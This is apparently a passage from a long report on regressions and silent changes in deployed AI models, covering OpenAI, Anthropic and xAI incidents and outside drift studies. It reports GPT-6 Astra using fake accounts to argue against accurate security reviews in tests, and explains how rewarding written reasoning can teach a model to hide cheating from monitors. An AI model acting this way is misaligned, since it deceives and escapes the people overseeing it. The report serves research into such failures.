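The choice of baseline also matters for GPT-6.1 Astra, which "regressed" compared with earlier models. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, but the technology journalist Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the UK's AI Security Institute had just published tests of it. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models, for example by using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Jackson credits OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a company with strong financial reasons to release a model shouldn't be the only one deciding.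 He also reports that OpenAI will build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on these failings.

### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Cancelling or withdrawing a version removes a fault only if no later model inherits it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a mostly harmless fault through several models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors and asked colleagues to include the two words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming, and the investigation did not find their cause.

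The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an option at the time, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher.

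OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit spread to answers without them. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. The habit could also spread because developers often reuse a model's own answers as worked examples in later training, which could include answers that earned a high reward partly for mentioning a goblin. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many goblins and gremlins, and further searching found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

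OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions, which did not remove the tendency from the weights.

When one model is trained while a fault in another is still being investigated, the fix can arrive a generation late. OpenAI notes that many model bugs cause a sudden drop in a test score and can be traced to a specific change. Mentions of goblins instead increased gradually, and no single mention was a problem, so the usual checks missed them. The company found the pattern because the words were easy to count and people thought to count them.

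On 7 May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training, across several releases in the GPT-5 series. Developers check this reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. If training also rewards the reasoning, a model can get a higher reward by writing thoughts that look acceptable without changing its actions, which makes the reasoning less useful as a warning.

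If that happened, the reasoning would look cleaner from one release to the next, which a developer could easily mistake for progress. Comparing two consecutive releases wouldn't reveal the problem if OpenAI had made the same mistake with both. Engineers would need to compare against a model trained without the accidental grading, and only the developer has the training setup to make one. Users could count goblins themselves, but they couldn't see which text OpenAI's training software was scoring. They know about the accidental grading because the company found it and chose to tell them.

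## Developers' reports on changes outside the weights

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen." In the explanation Willison quotes, Clinton said the weights are in a file that never changes, and that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same copy and run the same software.

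He may have been right about Claude 3, but his argument holds only while everything around the file also stays the same. Anthropic has since published two detailed reports on periods when Claude got worse for reasons outside the weights. xAI has given shorter explanations of three incidents involving Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Such faults are usually quick to fix because they don't require retraining the model, but finding them can take weeks.

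### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own software, but Anthropic aims to give users the same quality on all three. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that undermined that aim within a month.

On 5 August, the routing software began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for a coming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and more requests were misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked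 at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The routing was also "sticky", so once a message had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. If they always did, then at an error rate of 0.8%, about one conversation in 125 would go to the wrong server from start to finish, and a few people would report that Claude was broken while their colleagues saw nothing unusual.

The second fault began on 25 August. A misconfiguration of the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight.

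The third fault affected the sampling software, which narrows the possible next tokens to the most likely candidates and then picks one. A fault in the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs, sometimes made the software drop the most likely candidate. For example, a model writing the number of days in February of a leap year might give "29" a probability of 97%, "28" a probability of 2% and "30" a probability of 1%. If the software drops "29", the user gets "28" two times out of three and "30" the rest of the time, even though the weights strongly favored the correct answer.

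Anthropic had encountered a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. But the workaround had also been masking a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. Whether this fault appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could fail on one run and work on the next, so keeping the model, prompt and settings fixed was not enough to reproduce the problem.

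Anthropic rolled back the sampling code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled back Sonnet 4's as a precaution, although it couldn't reproduce the fault there. It then switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, and told customers they might want to readjust one of their sampling settings. The fix therefore also changed the models' behaviour slightly, while their names stayed the same.

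By late August, according to The Decoder, developers on Reddit, X and YouTube were widely sharing examples of Claude's weaker performance. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. On 9 September it listed two faults as resolved, and three days later it added that the second had also affected Opus 3.

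Anthropic admitted, in a passage that Willison reproduces in *Anthropic*, that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, a coding agent that writes a stray Thai character may notice the error, correct it and still pass the test, though the correction takes some of the user's time. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as calling the result a "confusing mix of reports".

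Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, thought this relied too heavily on evaluations and noted that there seemed to be no unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. He has a point about the compiler fault, since a unit test can check directly whether the software kept the most likely token, while an evaluation assesses only the finished answer. But this fault depended on the surrounding operations, so a test of the code in isolation might still have passed.

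### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and, in its report later that month, called it "the wrong tradeoff".

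This is the only one of the three changes that Anthropic describes explaining to users at the time, through a dialog box in the product. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes the change as quiet and reports complaints that the company had not highlighted it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, pointed to the dialog box, and a spokesperson pointed to an entry in the public changelog. That is more notice than most changes to the system layer get, but it had little effect. Anthropic later added start-up notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium effort. People who read an announcement and keep the default may still not connect the change with a disappointing answer three weeks later.

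The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. To make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume, Anthropic decided to clear the earlier reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. The bug caused the software to clear it again on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block.

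Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a leap-year error. It finds that the fault is in a calendar library, not her own function, and she goes to lunch. When she returns and asks for more changes, a bug in Claude Code makes the model progressively lose the reasons for its edits, though it can still see the edits themselves. It may then start rewriting the function it had already ruled out. Anthropic, which fixed the bug on 10 April, believes it also used up users' allowances faster than expected, because the constantly changing history stopped the servers from reusing stored work.

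The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so on 16 April the company added a line limiting models to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

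The instruction arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7. A programmer who compared the new model on 17 April with her memory of Opus 4.6 from the week before would have been comparing models with different weights and different system prompts. To separate their effects, she would have had to run both models with the same system prompt, as Anthropic did.

According to Anthropic, none of the three changes affected the API, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the weights were also unaffected. Customers who called the same models directly saw no such decline, which is strong evidence that the causes were in the product. An outside researcher who benchmarked the models through the API that spring would therefore have found nothing wrong. The faults in 2025, by contrast, did affect API customers.

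*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Many suspected that it was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic wrote in its report that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the weights, but in March the company had knowingly chosen a default that scored lower in its own tests. Less reasoning reduces both waiting time and computing costs, so it is unclear from the change alone which motive mattered more. In June 2026 Anthropic did deliberately limit how well Claude Fable 5 helped with some AI research, without notifying users. After the protests described in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it apologised and made the limits visible.

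### Why testing missed the Claude Code changes

Anthropic's tests detected slightly worse performance at lower effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The tests did not detect the problems with the other two changes.

Many Anthropic employees used Claude Code every day, but often in a version built for testing new features. An internal experiment made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. So did an unrelated change in how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that ran a new session straight through would not trigger it. Human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the bug, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later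 had its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The length limit reads like a rule about style. It passed testing because the evaluations covered too few kinds of work, and the engineers found harm only when they measured more.

The dates also made the complaints hard to interpret. Only the effort change was in effect until 26 March, when the deletion bug appeared. Both had ended by 10 April, and the length limit began on 16 April. A user who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have had no trouble until then, while a user who kept the default setting and left sessions idle during long breaks would have had two problems at once. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. An outside audit of thousands of Claude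 Code session logs, published while Anthropic was still investigating, had more success in finding a pattern.

OpenAI had run a similar investigation into its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large cause for users' complaints. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a sampling bug in under 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Part of the decline also seemed to come from a change in use. More sessions ran long enough that Codex had to replace the conversation with a summary, and its accuracy fell with each summary. Users' experience can therefore get worse because they are asking for harder things, even if the model and its instructions stay the same.

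During that investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees onto the same setup as its customers. Six months later, Anthropic promised that a larger share of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. OpenAI also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn a change on or off for some users, to reduce the number of variants in service. Anthropic, by contrast, promised gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce intelligence, along with trial periods and broader tests. A gradual rollout lets the developer compare the new version with the old one in live use, as an A/B test does. But it also puts more than one version in service, so two customers using the same product can have different versions, which makes their complaints harder for anyone outside the company to interpret.

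The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* concludes that apparent regressions in a model often come from changes to tools or infrastructure. The published cases fit that description, with exceptions such as GPT-4o. They may not be typical, though, because a company can admit to a software bug without casting doubt on the model it sells.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

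The Grok incidents were much easier to see. In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok's system prompt had a new line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out (posts quoted in Nolan (2025), *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI let users read the prompt, so they could identify the cause as well as the change in Grok's behavior.

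On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary. It stopped within a few hours. More than a day later, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, as quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI also said that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised to tighten its checks, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock and, as CNBC Africa reported, publish its system prompts on GitHub. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that X users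 were the first to spot the problem in both February and May.

Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of 7 July accidentally brought back a set of old instructions and was live for 16 hours. Using ablations, as Anthropic later did, xAI traced the behaviour to a few lines that told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to be engaging. When a thread already contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to add more.

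Publishing a prompt would have offered limited protection here, because it helps only if the model receives the published text, and nobody at xAI had meant to send these lines. If the new monitoring team was already working, it didn't stop such posts from appearing for most of a day either.

xAI stressed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the words of the statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. That is a fair description of what changed between 7 and 8 July. But a prompt can only draw out behaviour that the weights make possible. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that he wasn't surprised, given that developers first train such models on unfiltered online text. Deleting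 the instructions ended the incident and left the weights as they were, so a different prompt might produce similar posts.

The table lists all nine changes, using the companies' own accounts where they give dates. Times run from when each change took effect.

| What changed | Announced to users? | Time until noticed and fixed | Who noticed | Why checks did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August 2025: requests sent to wrong servers | No notice reported | Complaints rose sharply after 24 days; first fix after 30 | Users | Evaluations were not sensitive enough; few requests affected at first |
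| Claude, August 2025: corrupted output on TPUs | No notice reported | Date noticed not given; fixed after 8 days | Users' reports helped | No check for unexpected characters |
| Claude, August 2025: likeliest token lost | No notice reported | Date noticed not given; fixed after about 10 days (Haiku 3.5) or 18 (Opus 3) | Users' reports helped | Fault came and went; an old workaround had hidden it |
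| Claude Code, March 2026: lower default effort | Yes, in the product | Noticed soon after; reversed after 34 days | Users | Tests showed a slight drop, which Anthropic accepted |
| Claude Code, March 2026: earlier reasoning deleted | No notice reported | Date noticed not given; fixed after 15 days | Users | Needed an idle session; staff used different builds |
| Claude Code, April 2026: length limit in prompt | No notice reported | Noticed and removed within 4 days | Anthropic, while investigating users' complaints | Evaluations covered too little |
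| Grok, February 2025: told to ignore certain sources | No, but users could read the prompt | Time noticed not given; reversed at once when users objected | Users | Employee asked nobody for confirmation |
| Grok, May 2025: told how to answer on a political topic | No | Behaviour stopped within hours | Users | Someone bypassed the review process |
| Grok, July 2025: old instructions restored by accident | No | Noticed the next morning; live for 16 hours | xAI, with reports from users | xAI's statement does not explain |

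## Before-and-after studies by users and researchers

Users noticed most of the faults in Claude Code and Grok before the developers did. But people who sense that a model has got worse can rarely compare it with the old version. Some outsiders have looked for better evidence by asking a service the same questions on different dates or by reviewing logs of their own work. The best-known of these studies found a real change, but many readers misinterpreted it.

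### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the spring of 2023, many people believed that GPT-4 had gotten worse since its launch that March. Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI answered that models in the API were "static", and Willison (2023) pointed out that this did not cover ChatGPT. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered side by side in its API.

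| Task in the first preprint | Questions | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime (correct) | 500 | 97.6% to 2.4% | 7.4% to 86.8% |
| Write code that runs as delivered and passes its tests | 50 | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Sensitive questions (answered directly) | 100 | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Visual puzzles (correct) | 467 | up about 2 points, to 27.4% | up about 2 points, to 12.2% |

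James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse, though the question in headlines was whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

### A changed answer or a lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the first task were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that the models couldn't use shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In most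 cases no version did the arithmetic. The March GPT-4 would list the divisors it had to check, then answer without checking them.

Chen and colleagues revised their preprint in October 2023, and *Harvard Data Science Review* published an expanded version in 2024. The revised test used 1,000 numbers, both prime and composite, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If half the numbers were prime and the March version again got 97.6% of those right, it would have got about 70% of the composites right, far more than Narayanan and Kapoor found. The difference is probably because an ordinary set of composites contains many easy ones, such as multiples of 5. The June score is close to what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

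So after the correction, the decline was about a third of its original size. It still doesn't show that the June version had lost an ability. The researchers had asked both versions to think step by step, but GPT-4's average answer on the original 500 primes shrank from 821 characters to 4. The June version might have done better with a prompt that got it to write out its reasoning.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capabilities, which are what it can do given a suitable prompt, and its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. They argued that models acquire capabilities in pre-training, while frequent fine-tuning changes their behaviour. This division is less clear now that developers also teach skills in post-training, as Cursor did with Composer 2, but it still helps in interpreting test scores.

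Suppose a programmer asks both versions for a function that recognises leap years, and adds "the code only". Both write the same correct function, but the June version also puts three backticks and the word "python" above it, and three more backticks below. Chat windows use these marks to display code in a box, but they cause a syntax error when run as Python. If her software passes the reply straight to Python, it will stop working even though the model can still write the function.

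In the coding task, LeetCode, a site with programming exercises, accepted 26 of GPT-4's 50 answers in March and 5 in June. For the revised study, the researchers removed everything that wasn't code from the answers, and the June version's total rose to 35 while the March version's stayed at 26. The same June answers therefore amount to a decline of 21 problems or an improvement of 9, depending on whether formatting counts. The improvement could be luck, since with so few problems the 95% interval runs from roughly −1 to 37 percentage points, but these results don't suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

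Formatting changes can also make an update look better than it is. Chen and colleagues also tested a program that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia for answers, and its accuracy rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer but written it in a form that the program couldn't read.

None of this helps a customer whose product has stopped working, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. For safety, both behaviour and capability matter. GPT-4's rate of direct answers to one well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, fell from 78% to 31%. Its behaviour improved, but a model that has stopped giving dangerous answers to one prompt may still give them to another.

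Later papers often cite the study as evidence of silent updates, although customers could choose between the two snapshots by name. The critics could check the results because they could choose the same snapshots.

### Prompts that stop working

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied whether a prompt tuned to one model version will work on the next, using the task of detecting toxic comments. They tested five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023, with four ways of wording the request and two sets of texts: 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub. They treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update, which gave 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them, including 33 where it fell by more than 5%.

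Customers would have had to pick a new model name to get most of these updates, but one could arrive without any action because the alias gpt-3.5-turbo moved from a March 2023 snapshot to a June one. On the online comments, the effect of that change depended on the prompt. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples.

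Individual predictions also changed more than the average scores showed. Across all the updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong, and updates that raised overall accuracy nearly always made at least one previously correct answer wrong. In the GitHub set, 90% of the newly wrong answers concerned toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set, and this would matter more to a moderation team than the average score.

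The accuracy figures for the online comments have the same weakness as the prime-number test. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that called everything harmless would score 95.9%, better than any of the models did with any prompt. A model could therefore seem to improve just by flagging fewer comments. Ma and colleagues saw similar results with F1, a measure less affected by lopsided data, so the imbalance probably doesn't fully explain the regressions.

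### Telling change from noise

Models often answer the same question differently on the same day, so researchers need to measure how much two runs of one version differ before they compare two versions. Chen and colleagues made this measurement for an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, while two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June. Most of the change between March and June therefore came from the difference between versions rather than random variation.

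Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls such a comparison a null test. He criticises most research on drift for lacking the error analysis that this test is part of. His example is a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. If each figure came from 1,000 answers, the rise would be from four bad answers to nine, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

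A null test has to match the real comparison closely. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers had several chatbots score the same items twice a day for 25 days. Every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was the order of the items, which also changed from day to day, rather than daily drift, since one more day of news could hardly alter a judgement of actions taken months or years earlier.

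The form of a question can also make before-and-after comparisons misleading. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used 1.35 million trials on ten recent models to separate each model's judgment of a moral dilemma from its bias towards particular words. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly biased towards the word "no", whatever the question meant. An update that changed only this bias could look like a change of values, much as GPT-4's switch from "yes" to "no" looked like a loss of mathematical ability.

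Some shifts are too large to explain this way. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT models respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model played the user for 20 turns in each of 14 scenarios, and graders counted harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help. The researchers compared their results from early October 2025 with those of a mid-August benchmark that had used the same scenarios and the same alias, gpt-5-chat-latest. Harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October.

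GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in the simulated user or the grading is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's 3 October update, which trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress, may be the cause, but the alias didn't show which version had answered. In ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often as it did through the API alias that was supposed to match it.

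Test results can also depend on whether a model's reasoning is turned on. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until that share passed three-quarters. A researcher who tested only the default setting would have missed most of the change.

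More frequent tests can help date an update. *ChatLog* (Tu and colleagues, 2023) followed ChatGPT month by month and found that its scores changed in steps rather than smoothly. Its score on one reading-comprehension test fell from 58.1% in March 2023 to 48.2% in April. Its score on recognising emotions rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell back to 25.1% by September.

### One team's Claude Code logs

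Before Anthropic explained Claude Code's decline in spring 2026, Stella Laurenzo filed a detailed analysis of it on GitHub. LeadDev describes her as a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits Ben Vanik with the data analysis. Claude wrote the text, which Vanik also posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

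The analysis covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). Its main measure is how many files Claude read for each edit it made. That ratio was 6.6 until 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March and 2.0 over the next two weeks. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and users interrupted Claude more than six times as often per tool call.

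Vanik and Laurenzo also wanted to know how much the model was reasoning, but Claude Code had begun to hide the reasoning text in March. They estimated its length from the length of a signature attached to each block of reasoning, because the two were closely correlated where both were available. By this estimate, typical reasoning had shrunk by about two-thirds by late February. They linked the decline in quality to the hiding of the reasoning and suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load.

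Anthropic's later report confirmed the main complaint, that Claude Code had got worse. Two of the three causes, the lower default effort and the deletion bug, involved reasoning. InfoQ judged that the reported symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic identified, though Anthropic had not verified every claim.

It did not confirm the explanation. Boris Cherny of Anthropic replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that the hiding affected only the display and that missing text in the logs had probably skewed the analysis. The lower effort setting arrived a day before the hiding began, so the dates fit either cause. The evidence for rationing is also mixed, because after 8 March estimated reasoning was longer during American working hours than outside them.

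Part of the decline remains unexplained. The ratio of reads to edits had roughly halved by mid-February, before any of Anthropic's three changes. Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking, introduced on 9 February, in which the model sets how long it reasons. In another post, he told a user whose sessions had run at high effort that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. Anthropic's report doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes.

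The team's work had also changed in early March, from at most three sessions at once to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. The percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the good period, against nearly 15,000 in the bad one. Within the good period, the weekly ratio had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 without anyone reporting a problem. A script that detected Claude stopping early or dodging responsibility produced 173 alerts after 8 March and none before, but this difference means less than it seems because the team wrote the script in response to those failures.

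The logs are good evidence that Claude Code was handling this team's code differently, but much weaker evidence of why. Running the same tasks at both high and medium effort would at least have isolated the effect of the effort setting.

### Why complaints can mislead

The complaints about GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Code in 2026 were similar. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off, and Chen and colleagues' figures did not show whether he was right. In 2026, however, the users had found a real problem. An outsider could not have distinguished the two cases by the number or tone of the complaints.

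Large services will always have some unlucky users. If ten million people use an assistant and one in a thousand has an unusually bad week by chance, ten thousand people can honestly report a decline. A new fault that gave another one in a thousand a bad week would only double that number, and a popular post about a decline could also double it by prompting people to look for mistakes.

A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that a model is working well, because many people now run models in automated pipelines where nobody reads each answer. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that in such systems a drop in quality goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream". Complaints are most useful when they include the request and the faulty answer. Anthropic credited its eventual diagnosis to users who had sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

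### How customers test an update

A company that builds on someone else's model can test an update before releasing it to users. Suppose the programmer's employer runs an internal coding helper. The employer collects 200 past requests and sorts them by what could go wrong, such as date calculations, database queries and output that other software has to read. It decides what counts as a pass, runs the current version several times to see how much the results vary, then runs the new one with the same prompts and settings. Engineers compare the results for each group separately and read the cases that fail only with the new version. A small change to the prompt may fix the problem, or the engineers may stay with the old snapshot.

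*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives this routine a formal structure. "Production contracts" state what the model must do, a test suite covers each category of risk, and "compatibility gates" block an update that falls short. In the paper's example, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests and all structured output must be correctly formatted. The thresholds are separate because better database code could hide broken formatting in a single overall score.

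They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 prompts. Database and authentication code stayed stable from model to model, but structured output varied. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra data that a customer's software might not expect. They also saw a function from Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, and suspected a silent change to the infrastructure. Ordinary variation could also explain this, since some of their identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another.

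Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition, and say that nobody yet has a principled way to choose them or to decide how many runs are enough. Strict thresholds raise false alarms, loose ones miss regressions, and every extra run costs money. Ma and colleagues add that customers should record the prompt version along with the model version, because the best prompt can change. On the online comments, their most detailed prompt beat the other three on every model except the newest, where it scored 8.7 percentage points lower than the prompt with worked examples.

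A compatibility gate can block an update only if the old version is still available. A customer using an alias may not run the tests until the new version is already answering users, and can then only adapt the prompt or switch to another model.

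## Statistical monitoring of model services from outside

A customer can test an update carefully only after learning that it exists. Researchers have developed cheaper tests that detect whether a service has changed, but not whether it got better or worse. They have run some of these tests on commercial services for weeks or months, which provides some evidence of how often models change under the same name.

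### Comparing two sets of answers

Even an unchanged model's answers vary, so an outsider can't detect an update just by sending the same request on two dates and comparing the answers. Some of this variation is deliberate, and a setting called temperature controls how often the sampling software picks an unlikely token. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most likely token, but answers can still vary. Servers process many users' requests together, and both the other requests in a batch and the chip used slightly affect the arithmetic. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and found that the probabilities of the next token fluctuated around steady averages.

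The tester therefore checks whether the answers on the two dates come from the same probability distribution, with a two-sample test. This involves collecting a set of answers on each date and calculating one number, the test statistic, that measures how far apart the two sets are.

A permutation test then shows whether that number is larger than chance would usually produce. The test pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the statistic. If the service hasn't changed, splitting the answers by date should be no different from splitting them at random. If only 1% of the random splits give a statistic as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

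The methods differ mainly in which part of the answer they compare, and this largely determines what they cost.

### Comparing passages of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole passages. In their main experiment, a model continues 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, ten times each, for up to 50 tokens. Two continuations are almost never identical, so counting exact matches would reveal little. The test instead counts the positions at which two continuations have the same token, and calculates

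distance = (average matches within set A) + (average matches within set B) − 2 × (average matches between A and B)

If continuations from the same date share six tokens on average, and continuations from different dates share five, the distance is 6 + 6 − 10 = 2. If the service hasn't changed, the distance should be close to zero.

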